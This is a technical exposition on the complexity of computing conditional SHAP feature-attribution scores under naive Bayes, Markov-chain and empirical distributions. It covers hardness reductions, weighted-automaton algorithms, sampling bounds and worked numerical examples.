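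Van den Broeck and colleagues assume in the journal version that all parameters are rational numbers, but they do not discuss how long these numbers are. The conference version has the same exponentials. Powers of e are irrational, but using powers of 2 with a larger m easily fixes this. The length is a more serious problem. If we write each probability as an ordinary fraction, the reduction has to write exponentially many digits, so it doesn't run in polynomial time. If we restrict the reduction to lists whose ratios are short, it starts from a problem that is already easy.

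The proof therefore works if the description of the distribution gives the ratios by their exponents, so that e^(46 billion) takes only a few dozen digits. It does not establish NP-hardness for probabilities written as fractions. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its weights are the exponents themselves.

Ratios this large would also never come from data. If we estimate the probabilities by counting cases in a dataset of a million patients, the smallest non-zero probability is one in a million, so no ratio can exceed a million and no log-ratio can exceed 14.

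### When coalitions share a posterior

The record of reachable totals also leads to a fast algorithm for some naive Bayes distributions. The posterior depends on S only through the sum of its log-ratios, and the Shapley weight depends only on its size. We can therefore group the coalitions by size and sum. Let N(k, s) be the number of coalitions with k members whose log-ratios add up to s, and let b be the log of the starting odds. Then

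SHAP(X0) = Σ over k and s of [ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! ] · N(k, s) · [ 1 − σ(b + s) ]

We fill in the table of counts by adding the tests one at a time. A new test with log-ratio t changes N(k, s) to N(k, s) + N(k − 1, s − t), since each coalition either leaves the test out or includes it. The running time is polynomial if only polynomially many different sums can occur.

For example, suppose there are 30 tests whose ratios are all powers of 2, from 2 to 1,024. The exponents in any coalition add up to a whole number between 0 and 300, so there are at most 31 × 301 = 9,331 groups, compared with about a billion coalitions. If all 30 tests have the same ratio, 31 groups are enough. If the ratios are 30 different primes, each group contains a single coalition, so grouping doesn't reduce the computation.

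We can approximate the score by rounding the log-ratios so that many of the sums coincide. Rounding each one to the nearest multiple of a step d shifts the log-odds of a coalition by at most n·d/2. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the score changes by at most n·d/8. For 30 tests, a step of 0.0026 keeps the error below 0.01. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires about ten times as many groups.

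A better approximation uses the fact that odds multiply. Any fixed power of the odds multiplies in the same way, so its totals over coalitions also come from a short product, such as (1 + 2^s·z)(1 + 3^s·z)(1 + 5^s·z) for the power s. This remains true if s is imaginary, which makes the power a combination of a sine and a cosine of the log-odds. On a limited range, a sum of such waves can approximate σ closely, and the number of waves needed grows only polynomially with the range and the number of correct digits. If the probabilities are fractions of polynomial length, the log-odds stay within a polynomial range. We can then compute the score of X0 to any polynomial number of digits in polynomial time, even with prime ratios.

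That precision would be enough to detect the tiny gap in the reduction, so if P ≠ NP, no reduction with a gap of that size can work for probabilities written as fractions. The exact comparison with a threshold may still be hard in that encoding, but only when the score agrees with the threshold to more digits than a polynomial-time calculation of this kind can produce. When ratios are given by their exponents, the range of the log-odds can be exponentially large, and the method is no longer fast.

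### Other distributions and models

Van den Broeck and colleagues extend the theorem to every class of distributions that includes naive Bayes as a special case. Three of these are widely used:

- **Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth.** Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The graph of a naive Bayes distribution is a star with X0 at the centre, which is already a tree, so even the lowest possible bound does not exclude it. The polytrees mentioned earlier also include it.
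- **Markov networks and factor graphs.** These describe a distribution as a product of factors, each of which involves a few features. Naive Bayes needs only n factors, one for each pair X0 and X_i.
- **Decomposable probabilistic circuits.** These build up a distribution from sums and products, in such a way that many probabilities are quick to compute.

The theorem also extends to any class of models that contains a function of X0 alone. This includes logistic regressions, as well as linear regressions and decision trees, although the last two are tractable when features are independent. For example, a logistic regression with a weight of 1 on X0 and 0 on everything else outputs 0.5 when X0 = 0 and about 0.731 when X0 = 1. Shapley values are linear and a constant has a score of zero, so this model's scores are about 0.231 times those of F = X0, which gives X0 a score of about 0.051 in the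 disease example. An algorithm that computes Shapley values for any of these model classes would therefore also solve the original problem.

The scores remain hard to compute even if the model returns a leaf of the network, a feature that influences no others, instead of the parent. To show this, the proof adds two features in a chain, X0 → X(n+1) → X(n+2), each an exact copy of the one before. It then hides X0 and X(n+1), so that they are no longer players, and has the model return X(n+2). This leaf always has the same value as X0, so the scores are the same as before. All these extensions rely on the original reduction, so they too need ratios given by their exponents.

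### Estimating the score by sampling

Finding the exact score may be hard, but v(S) for a single coalition takes at most n multiplications, so sampling orderings at random is a cheap way to estimate the score. How many orderings this requires depends on the range r of the amounts a feature can add. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of random samples can stray from its expected value. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

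ln(2/δ) · r² / (2ε²)

orderings. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, a feature can add anything from −1 to 1, so r = 2. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 73,778 orderings. For F = X0, revealing X0 never lowers the expected output, so r = 1 and 18,445 orderings are enough. Neither figure depends on the number of features. With 100 features, 73,778 orderings take around seven million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

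If the variance of the added amounts is known, Maleki and colleagues instead use Chebyshev's inequality, by which the number of orderings needed is the variance divided by δε². In the disease example the variance is about 0.034, so 6,750 orderings are enough. They also suggest sampling each coalition size separately, which helps when the added amounts vary more between sizes than within them. The same orderings can be used for every feature, but the 95 percent probability then applies to each score separately. By Hoeffding's inequality, 165,881 orderings are needed for all the scores of a 100-feature model to be within 0.01 at once.

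Sampling also works for other models. Once X0 is known, the remaining features are independent, so v(S) is the average of two expected outputs, one for X0 = 1 and one for X0 = 0, weighted by the posterior. For a decision tree, both expected outputs are quick to compute exactly. This is also why the computation is no longer hard if X0 has to come first in every ordering. For a neural network, we can estimate v(S) by drawing X0 from the posterior, then the unknown features given X0, and running the network on the result. Companeetz and colleagues show that the error in the final score is at most a constant factor larger than the errors in v(S).

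An error of 0.01 is small enough for most explanations, but the threshold question can require far more precision. Each additional decimal place of precision requires 100 times as many orderings. Detecting a balanced split among 30 numbers would require an error of about 10^(−10). By the formula, that takes about 1.8 × 10^20 orderings, far more than the billion or so coalitions in the exact sum.

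## Markov chains and weighted automata

A Markovian distribution puts the features in a fixed order and makes each one depend only on the one before it. In a simple model of the weather, for example, today's weather helps predict tomorrow's, but yesterday's adds nothing once we know today's. We specify such a distribution by giving the probabilities for the first feature and a transition matrix for each later step. The matrices may differ.

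Features are dependent under Markovian distributions, as they are under naive Bayes. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that exact conditional SHAP scores are still tractable under Markovian distributions for weighted automata, a large class of models. This was the first such result that did not assume independent features.

### A chain of three features

Suppose three binary features form a chain. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later feature has the same value as the one before it with probability 0.8. The model is F = X3 and the input is (1,1,1).

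If we know only X2, then X3 = 1 with probability 0.8. If we know only X1, then X3 = 1 if the value stays the same twice or changes twice, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If we know both, the probability is 0.8, because X1 no longer matters once X2 is known.

| Known features | Expected output | Added by X1 | Added by X2 | Added by X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
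| X1 | 0.68 | – | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| X2 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.2 |
| X1, X2 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| X3, with or without others | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

With the three-feature weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the scores are 0.06 for X1, 0.12 for X2 and 0.32 for X3. They add up to 0.5, the prediction minus the average prediction.

Now let the chain have n features and let F be the last one, X_n. While X_n is unknown, the expected output depends only on the known feature nearest to it. If that feature is d steps away, the expected output is 1/2 + 0.6^d/2. With 31 features, there are 30 possible distances, plus the case in which nothing is known, so the 2^30 coalitions of the other features produce only 31 different values.

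It is also easy to count how often each value occurs. In a random ordering, the nearest feature ahead of X_n is d steps away if, among X_n and the d features just before it in the chain, the farthest one comes first and X_n comes second. This has probability 1/(d(d + 1)), so

SHAP(X_n) = 1/2 − 1/2 · Σ over d from 1 to n − 1 of [ 0.6^d / (d(d + 1)) ]

The formula gives 0.32 for three features and about 0.305 for 31.

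If F is a feature in the middle of the chain, the nearest known feature on each side matters. For X16 in a chain of 31 features, the nearest known feature on each side can be at any of 15 distances, or no feature on that side may be known. That gives 16 possibilities per side and at most 256 combinations.

### The chain and the star

Under naive Bayes, each test is linked directly to the parent X0, so knowing one test's result cannot make another test irrelevant to X0. Thirty tests could therefore produce more than a billion different posteriors.

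The hardness result of Van den Broeck and colleagues for Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth is consistent with the result for Markov chains. Naive Bayes stars and Markov chains are both trees, so both have treewidth 1, but the bounded-treewidth class is hard because it contains the stars, and no chain contains a star with more than two leaves. Low treewidth guarantees that each v(S) is quick to compute, but it does not limit how many different values v(S) can take.

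### Weighted automata

For F = X3, we could count the coalitions by hand. To handle more complicated models, Marzouk and de la Higuera express the model, the distribution and the coalitions all as weighted automata.

A weighted automaton has a start vector α, an end vector β and one square matrix A_σ for each symbol σ of a finite alphabet. Its output on a sequence w is the product

f(w) = αᵀ · A_w1 · A_w2 · … · A_wn · β

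Each matrix has one row per state. For example, let the alphabet be 0 and 1, and take two states with start vector (1, 0) and end vector (0, 1). Let A_0 be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let A_1 have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it adds the first entry of a vector to the second. Reading the sequence 1011 turns the start vector into (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and finally (1, 3). The end vector picks out the second entry, 3, so this automaton counts the 1s in a sequence.

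Weighted automata are useful here because their outputs are easy to sum over all sequences of a given length. By the distributive law, the sum over all sequences of length n is αᵀ(A_0 + A_1)ⁿβ. In the example, A_0 + A_1 has rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the top-right entry of its cube is 12, the total number of 1s in the eight sequences of length three. For sequences of length 100, the same calculation sums 2^100 outputs with 100 small matrix multiplications.

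An ordinary finite automaton, which accepts or rejects a sequence, is a weighted automaton whose weights are 0 and 1. Hidden Markov models can also be written as weighted automata, as can some recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state. In a second-order network, the update multiplies entries of the old state by entries of the input vector. If the activation function is linear, each symbol multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Li, Precup and Rabusseau, 2020) shows that these linear networks correspond one to one with weighted automata of the same size.

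Most neural networks are not linear, but a weighted automaton can serve as an approximate surrogate for one. A common way to build the surrogate is spectral learning, which uses a table called the Hankel matrix. The table has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each cell holds the model's output on the prefix followed by the suffix. A weighted automaton with d states can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has rank at most d. In the counting example, each cell is the number of 1s in the prefix plus the number in the suffix, so the rank is 2. For a neural network, one runs the network to fill in part of the table, approximates that part with a low-rank table, and computes the automaton's matrices from the result.

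Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose this method for a transformer with one attention layer, after rewriting attention as a recurrent computation that keeps running totals. They chose automata because established algorithms can multiply them, minimize them and test whether two are equivalent. But their table has a row for every sequence up to a chosen length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sequences of length two alone require 2.5 billion rows. Other networks take vectors of real numbers as input, so they have no finite alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts a different kind of automaton for such inputs, but the theorem on Markovian distributions does not cover that kind.

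Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that earlier work on surrogates assumed, without a formal argument, that automata are more transparent than neural networks. Their theorem provides such an argument by showing that exact SHAP scores are tractable for weighted automata even under Markovian distributions. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing the scores is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU activations, even if the features are independent. However, a surrogate's scores are exact only for the surrogate, and how well they describe the original network depends on how closely the surrogate approximates it.

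### Coalitions as patterns

Marzouk and de la Higuera write each coalition as a pattern so that an automaton can read it. The pattern shows the input's value for each known feature and the placeholder # for each unknown one. For the input 111, the coalition containing only X2 is the pattern #1#.

Removing feature i from a coalition means replacing position i of the pattern with #. If the feature was already unknown, nothing changes. The SHAP score can then be written as

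SHAP(i) = Σ over k from 1 to n of (1/k) · average over patterns p with k known features of [ v(p) − v(p with position i replaced by #) ]

For X2 in the three-feature chain, the calculation is:

| Known features (k) | Patterns | Differences | Average | Divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1##, #1#, ##1 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 11#, 1#1, #11 | 0.12, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

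The total is 0.12, as before. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of placeholders instead of the number of known features, and omits the full coalition. With those weights, the three scores would sum to about 0.377 instead of 0.5. This appears to be a misprint, and correcting it doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

The score is now a combination of 2n averages, two for each k. Each average can still cover exponentially many patterns, and each v(p) is a sum over all sequences w′ that match p. The remaining task is to express both sums as sums over the outputs of automata.

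### The machines

Reading sequences and patterns together requires a weighted transducer, which is a weighted automaton that reads two sequences in parallel and has one matrix for each pair of symbols. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a transducer that computes P(w′ | p), the probability of a full sequence w′ given the known features in p. By Bayes' rule,

P(w′ | p) = P(w′) · [1 if w′ matches p, otherwise 0] / P(p)

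where P(p) is the probability that a random sequence matches the pattern. Each part of this formula gets its own machine, and another machine selects the patterns with k known features.

| What the machine computes | What its states record |
|---|---|
| P(w′) | The position and the last symbol of w′ |
| Whether w′ matches p | Nothing, because it checks each pair of symbols separately |
| 1/P(p) | The position, and the position and value of the last known feature |
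| The uniform distribution over patterns with k known features | The position and the number of placeholders so far |

The last machine accepts either the input's own value or a placeholder at each position. It gives each pattern with k known features a weight of 1 divided by the number of such patterns, and every other pattern a weight of zero. For the averages with feature i removed, the machines for matching and for 1/P(p) treat position i as unknown, whatever the pattern contains there.

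### Dividing by the probability of a pattern

Most of these machines are easy to build, but 1/P(p) is a problem because the reciprocal of a weighted automaton usually isn't a weighted automaton, although the sum and product of two weighted automata are. P(p) is a sum over all the sequences that match the pattern, and we can't find the reciprocal of a sum by adding up reciprocals.

In a Markov chain, however, P(p) is also a product, with one factor for the first known feature and one for each later known feature given the previous one. Suppose we extend the earlier chain to five features and take the pattern 1#1#1. The first 1 has probability 0.5. Each later 1 is two steps after the last known feature, so its conditional probability is 0.68. Therefore

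P(1#1#1) = 0.5 · 0.68 · 0.68 ≈ 0.231

and the reciprocal is the product of the separate reciprocals, 2 · (1/0.68) · (1/0.68) ≈ 4.33. An automaton can compute this while reading the pattern from left to right. When it reads a placeholder, it multiplies by 1. When it reads a known value, it multiplies by the reciprocal of the probability of that value given the last known feature. To find this factor, it only needs to know where it is, where the last known feature was and what value that feature had.

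The conditional probabilities across gaps come from multiplying the transition matrices in between. For example, 0.68 is a diagonal entry of the square of the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). For 100 binary features, this automaton has 101 · 101 · 3 = 30,603 states, where the factor of 3 covers the two values and the case in which nothing is known yet. An automaton that recorded the whole pattern would need exponentially many states.

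Marzouk and de la Higuera assume that all starting and transition probabilities are positive, so that the probability P(p) of a pattern p is never zero. This assumption is stronger than the proof needs if the input can occur, because a pattern made from an input is at least as probable as the input.

### Adding everything up

We combine the machines in three steps. First, we multiply the model's output F(w′) by P(w′ | p) and sum over all sequences w′. This step, called projection, turns the transducer into a weighted automaton that reads a pattern p and outputs v(p). For the pattern 1## in the three-feature chain, the matching sequences 100, 101, 110 and 111 have probabilities 0.08, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32. The probabilities of the two sequences that end in 1 add up to 0.34, and dividing by P(p) = 0.5 gives the earlier value of 0.68.

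Next, we multiply this automaton by the one for the uniform distribution over patterns with k known features. Finally, we sum over all patterns by adding the matrices for the different symbols and raising the result to the power n. These two steps give the average of v(p) over all coalitions of size k without enumerating them.

The whole computation takes polynomial time, but following the construction literally would be very slow. Multiplying automata multiplies their numbers of states, so with 100 binary features and a two-state model, the final matrices could have more than 10^11 rows. Most of these states can never occur, because each automaton stores the current position separately and the stored positions always match. If the automata share one position counter, only about 41,000 combinations remain at each position. Computing one score then takes tens of millions of multiplications,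 which a laptop can do in seconds.

### Decision trees and other models

A disjoint DNF is a DNF formula in which no two terms can be true at once. Marzouk and de la Higuera convert such formulas into weighted automata. Take the formula

(X1 and X3 and X4) or (not X1 and X2 and X3) or (X2 and not X3)

The formula's terms correspond to the patterns 1#11, 011# and #10#. A five-state automaton can check each pattern, and adding the three gives a 15-state automaton that outputs the number of true terms on any input. Because the terms are disjoint, that number is 0 or 1, which is the value of the formula. For a general DNF formula, the number could be 2 or more, so the construction fails.

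The theorem also covers decision trees, because each path to a leaf labelled 1 is a term and an input follows only one path. For regression trees, we can weight each path by the value of its leaf. Marzouk and colleagues later gave conversions for sums of regression trees and for linear regression, so the theorem also covers these models.

The theorem can't help with models whose exact Shapley explanations are already hard to compute when the features are independent. Independent features are a special case of a Markov chain, in which all rows of each transition matrix are the same. The explanations therefore remain hard to compute for logistic regression, sigmoid networks and forests that classify by majority vote.

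### The order of the features

The algorithm must be given the order in which the features form a chain. Text and time series have a natural order, but a loan applicant's income, age and length of employment do not. An order that works for one distribution can fail for another, and rearranging the features can destroy the Markov property. Suppose we reorder the three features of the earlier chain as X1, X3, X2. If X3 = 1, then X2 = 1 has probability 0.94 when X1 = 1 but 0.5 when X1 = 0. X2 depends on both features before it, so the distribution is not Markovian in this order.

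For features without a natural order, Marzouk and colleagues include the order in the description of the distribution, so someone must find it before the algorithm runs. The model must also be expressible as a small automaton that reads the features in the same order. Decision trees meet this requirement because each path can be written as a pattern in any order.

### Longer memory

An n-gram model predicts each symbol from several preceding ones, and the number of preceding symbols it uses is its order. Marzouk and de la Higuera remark in their conclusion that their construction extends easily to such distributions if the order is reasonably small.

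The algorithm also works for higher-order Markov chains if we group the features into blocks. For example, if each feature depends on the two before it, successive pairs of features form an ordinary Markov chain, and the algorithm gives a score for each pair. The alphabet grows quickly with the order of the chain. With ten symbols and blocks of five, there are 100,000 combined symbols.

Scores for single features are more difficult, because knowing the nearest feature no longer makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Suppose there are six features, where X1 indicates whether a patient has a disease, X3 and X5 each copy the value two places back, and X2, X4 and X6 are tests that each depend on the feature just before. Every feature depends on at most the two before it. But if we know only test results, every result is evidence about the disease status, just as under naive Bayes. With the likelihood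 ratios 2, 3 and 5 from the earlier disease example, the eight coalitions of tests again produce eight different posteriors.

No small automaton can compute 1/P(p) for a longer chain of this kind, as the rank of the Hankel matrix shows. Suppose there are 30 tests with different prime ratios and the starting odds are 1. Each row stands for a set of known tests from the first half of the chain, and each column for a set from the second half. If the odds from the two sets are r and s, the entry is 1/(1 + rs) multiplied by factors that depend only on the row or only on the column. Without those factors, this is a Cauchy matrix, which has full rank when all the values of r are different and all the values of s are different. The factors do not change the rank, so the automaton needs at least 2^15 = 32,768 states, and this number doubles with every two tests added. Making the copies very slightly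 unreliable, so that all transition probabilities are positive, does not lower the rank.

The reduction from number partitioning also applies here. With F = X1, a coalition that contains a copy of X1 contributes nothing to X1's score, so only coalitions of tests matter. The reduction isolates the balanced subsets by computing the score at two starting odds, one just above and one just below the point that corresponds to a balanced split, and taking the difference. Computing exact scores for single features is therefore #P-hard even when each feature depends on only the two before it, at least if the likelihood ratios are given by their exponents, as in the naive Bayes proof.

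### Circuits

Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest studying deterministic decomposable circuits next. This class includes decision trees and is tractable when features are independent. Later papers do not settle whether it remains tractable under Markovian distributions. Marzouk and colleagues leave circuits out of their comparison of models, and Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study interventional SHAP for a different class of models. In June 2026, Companeetz and colleagues still mentioned efficient algorithms for circuits only under product distributions.

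The answer is no for circuits in general, because even their average output is #P-hard to compute under a Markov chain. A short reduction shows this. It starts from a CNF formula, such as (a or b) and (not a or b), and creates two features for each occurrence of a variable, so the four occurrences here give a chain of eight features. The first feature of each pair is a fair coin toss, independent of all earlier features, and the second is a copy of the first.

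An AND gate joins the circuit's two halves. One half takes only the coin tosses as input and checks that they satisfy every clause, treating each occurrence as a separate variable. The other half takes only the copies as input and checks that all occurrences of the same variable agree. The halves share no features, so the AND gate is decomposable. Within each half, the clauses or variables also use separate features, and the OR gates are easy to make deterministic.

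Because the copies always equal the coin tosses, the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the tosses describe a solution of the formula. The example has two solutions, since b must be true and a can be either. The circuit therefore outputs 1 for two of the 16 possible outcomes, so its average output is 2/16, and multiplying by 16 recovers the number of solutions. By the efficiency identity, an oracle for SHAP scores would give this average for any CNF formula, so it could count the formula's solutions. The argument also applies to interventional SHAP, whose scores have the same total. If all transition probabilities must be positive, we can let each copy fail with a tiny probability and recover the count by rounding. Unlike the naive Bayes reduction, this one works for probabilities written as ordinary fractions of reasonable length.

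The reduction relies on a circuit that can compare features far apart in the chain. A small automaton can't do this in general, because it reads the features in order and can store only limited information about earlier ones. Some circuits have the same restriction, such as ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the features one at a time in a fixed order. If that order matches the chain, the diagram is a finite automaton of size polynomial in the diagram's, so its SHAP scores are tractable.

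## Empirical distributions, where the dataset itself is the source of hardness

The empirical distribution gives each of a dataset's m rows probability 1/m, so a row that occurs twice has probability 2/m. It doesn't require choosing or fitting a family of distributions, and it preserves any dependencies between features in the data. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes it as a practical proxy for the true distribution.

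Under this distribution, v(S) is the model's average output over the rows that agree with the input x on every feature in S. If no row does, the average is undefined, and Van den Broeck and colleagues set v(S) to 0.

Computing SHAP scores under an empirical distribution is #P-hard for any class of models that contains, for each feature, a function of that feature alone. As with naive Bayes, the model F = X0 is enough for hardness, so the result covers decision trees and linear regression. Marzouk and colleagues list this case as NP-hard, a weaker claim. The #P-hardness result applies only to conditional SHAP. On the same dataset, interventional scores can be computed in polynomial time for trees, linear regression and weighted automata.

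The result is surprising because so few inputs have nonzero probability under an empirical distribution. A naive Bayes distribution over 100 binary features can spread its probability over 2^100 inputs, but a dataset with 1,000 rows contains at most 1,000 distinct inputs, and one pass over the rows gives v(S) for any coalition S. The naive Bayes proof also needed enormous likelihood ratios, whereas the distribution here is just a table of 0s and 1s.

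### A dataset of three rows

Suppose a dataset has three binary features and the rows (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The model is F = X0 and the input is the first row, (1,1,1).

| Known features | Matching rows | v(S) | Added by X0 | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| X1 | First and second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X2 | First and third | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X1, X2 | First | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

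SHAP(X0) is the weighted sum 2/9 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 7/18. The other two features have scores of 5/36 each, and the three scores add up to 2/3, which is the prediction minus the average prediction.

We can also get the score by counting. The first row matches every coalition and is the only one with output 1. If ℓ of the other rows match S, then v(S) = 1/(ℓ + 1). Let a(ℓ, k) be the number of coalitions of k features, not including X0, that exactly ℓ of the other rows match. Here a(2, 0) = 1, a(1, 1) = 2 and a(0, 2) = 1. The totals of v(S) for each coalition size are therefore

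- v_0 = 1/3
- v_1 = 2/2 = 1
- v_2 = 1/1 = 1

and SHAP(X0) = 1 − (1/3 · 1/3 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/3 · 1) = 7/18, as before.

With m other rows and n other features, there are only (m + 1)(n + 1) of these counts. Finding them is hard, but computing the score from them then takes a few additions.

### The formula behind the table

The counts also give the number of solutions of a positive partitioned 2CNF formula. Such a formula has two groups of variables, U1 to Um and V1 to Vn, and each clause has the form (Ui or Vj), with no negations. Making every variable true satisfies the formula, but Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting its solutions is #P-hard.

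To turn the formula into a table, we make one row for each U variable and one column for each V variable. We write 0 in row i and column j if the formula contains the clause (Ui or Vj), and 1 if it doesn't. The formula (U1 or V2) and (U2 or V1) gives the rows (1,0) and (0,1). These are the X1 and X2 values in the second and third rows of the dataset above.

Now choose a set S of V variables to be false. Any U variable that shares a clause with one of them must be true, and the remaining U variables can be either. The free ones are exactly those whose rows have a 1 in every column of S, so they are the rows that match S. If ℓ rows match, S extends to 2^ℓ solutions. In the example:

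| False V variables | Matching rows | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| V1 | 1 | 2 |
| V2 | 1 | 2 |
| V1, V2 | 0 | 1 |

The formula therefore has nine solutions. Van den Broeck and colleagues express this with a polynomial in two variables whose coefficients are the counts:

P(y, z) = Σ over ℓ and k of a(ℓ, k) · y^ℓ · z^k

Here P(y, z) = y² + 2yz + z², and P(2, 1) = 9. In general, setting y = 2 and z = 1 gives the number of solutions.

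Each coalition thus adds 2^ℓ to the number of solutions, and its contribution to the SHAP score depends on 1/(ℓ + 1). A single score combines all the counts, so we complete the proof by querying an oracle for the scores of several slightly different datasets and using them to separate the counts.

### Recovering the counts from scores

Extra columns separate the coalition sizes. Suppose we add c copies of the X0 column to the dataset. Once a copy is known, only the first row matches and X0 adds nothing, so X0 contributes only when it comes ahead of all its copies. This has probability 1/(c + 1), and

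SHAP(X0) = 1/(c + 1) − Σ over k from 0 to n of [ k! (n + c − k)! / (n + c + 1)! ] · v_k

The copies change the weights but not the totals v_k. For the three-row dataset:

| Copies of X0 | Weights of v_0, v_1 and v_2 | SHAP(X0) | Weighted sum of the v_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 7/18 | 11/18 |
| 1 | 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/5, 1/20, 1/30 | 11/60 | 3/20 |

This gives three linear equations in three unknowns, whose only solution is v_0 = 1/3, v_1 = 1 and v_2 = 1. The coefficients come from reciprocals of binomial coefficients, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that such a system always has a unique solution.

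Their own proof adds columns of zeros instead of copies. No row matches a coalition that contains such a column, so by their convention the coalition's value is 0 with or without X0. They also add columns of ones to keep the width constant. These rule out no rows, so they don't affect the score of X0, and the equations are the same as with copies. In the version with copies, x is a row of every dataset, so every coalition has a match. The problem is therefore hard even without the zero convention.

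Extra rows then separate the numbers of matching rows. Suppose we add more rows that have 1s everywhere except in X0 and its copies, so that the dataset has g rows (including the first) that match every coalition of the other features. Then v(S) falls from 1/(ℓ + 1) to 1/(ℓ + g), and

v_k = a(0, k)/g + a(1, k)/(g + 1) + … + a(m, k)/(g + m)

Setting g to 1, 2, …, m + 1 gives m + 1 equations for the m + 1 unknown counts. In the example, the totals v_1 for g = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2/3 and 1/2:

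- a(0, 1)/1 + a(1, 1)/2 + a(2, 1)/3 = 1
- a(0, 1)/2 + a(1, 1)/3 + a(2, 1)/4 = 2/3
- a(0, 1)/3 + a(1, 1)/4 + a(2, 1)/5 = 1/2

The only solution is a(1, 1) = 2, with the other two counts equal to 0. The coefficients form a Cauchy matrix, which always has an inverse.

The whole procedure requires (m + 1)(n + 1) datasets. For a formula with 30 variables in each group, that is 961 datasets, none with more than 61 rows or 61 columns. An algorithm that computed exact SHAP scores in polynomial time could therefore count the solutions of any such formula in polynomial time.

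The scores must be exact, or very nearly so, because this Cauchy matrix is the Hilbert matrix. With only ten equations, it can magnify a relative error by a factor of about 10^13.

### Why the model hardly matters

Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove the converse, that given an oracle that computes the probability that such a formula is true when its variables are independent, one can compute the SHAP scores of any model on any dataset. By linearity, the model's scores are a weighted sum of the scores of m simple models, each of which outputs 1 on one of the m rows and 0 on the others. Each simple model's weight is the original model's output on that row. The scores of each simple model follow from counts like a(ℓ, k).

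A neural network is therefore no harder to explain on a dataset than the model F = X0, apart from the time it takes to run the network on each row. The difficulty depends entirely on which feature values x shares with each row, whereas with independent features it depended entirely on the model.

The same theorem affects TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for tree models, because a small tree can encode any dataset as a distribution.

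### Few features, few rows or few matches

If there are few features, we can go through all 2^n coalitions without rereading the dataset for each one. In one pass, we group the rows by the set of features on which they agree with x. The rows that match a coalition S are those whose agreement set contains S, and a standard method for summing over supersets counts them for every S with n · 2^(n−1) additions. A second run adds up their outputs. However many rows there are, each run takes about ten million additions for 20 features and about 2 × 10^13 for 40.

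If there are few rows, we can group the coalitions by the set of rows that match them, because v(S) depends only on this set. With m rows, there are at most 2^m such sets. Let N(k, R) be the number of coalitions with k members whose matching rows are exactly the set R. We fill in these counts one feature at a time, as in the naive Bayes case. Adding a feature to a coalition removes from R the rows that disagree with x on that feature. With ten rows and 1,000 features, the table of counts has about a million entries, compared with 2^1000 coalitions.

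The running time is polynomial in the number of features for any fixed number of rows, but it can double with each added row. Most datasets have far more rows than features, so the method rarely helps in practice.

Having many different row sets doesn't necessarily make the scores hard to compute. Suppose 30 rows each disagree with x on one feature, a different one for each row. Each coalition of these features then leaves a different set of rows, so there are over a billion sets. But a coalition of k features always leaves 30 − k rows, so the counts depend only on k.

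The scores are also easy to compute if the rows have little in common with x. Suppose x is in the dataset and no other row agrees with it on more than d features. Each other row then agrees with x on every feature in at most 2^d coalitions, so at most m · 2^d coalitions have a matching row besides x. For every other coalition S, v(S) = F(x). With 1,000 rows and d = 10, about a million coalitions need to be examined. Data with continuous features usually meet this condition, although their exact scores are also the least informative.

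Sampling works for any dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi give a procedure that starts with all the rows, reveals the features in some order and deletes the rows that disagree with x at each step. A row that disagrees with x on half of 100 features is deleted after about two steps on average, so with 1,000 such rows, the 73,778 orderings from the earlier Hoeffding bound would take about 150 million comparisons.

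### Inputs that match no row

The zero convention doesn't matter if x is in the dataset, because x then matches every coalition. But people often want to explain a prediction for an input outside the dataset, such as a new loan applicant. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that even a large empirical distribution often gives plausible inputs zero probability.

Suppose the dataset has only the rows (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the input is (1,1,1) and the model is F = X1. The prediction is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the scores should add up to 1/2. No row has X0 = 1, and no row has both X1 = 1 and X2 = 1. Only the empty coalition, {X1} and {X2} have a matching row, and their values are 1/2, 1 and 0. The convention gives every other coalition the value 0, including the full coalition.

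The resulting scores are −1/3 for X0, 1/6 for X1 and −1/3 for X2. They add up to −0.5, which would imply a below-average prediction, although the prediction is above average. The scores also depend on where zero lies on the output scale. If we add 10 to every output, the features affect the model's output exactly as before, but the total changes from −0.5 to −10.5 because the unmatched coalitions keep the value 0.

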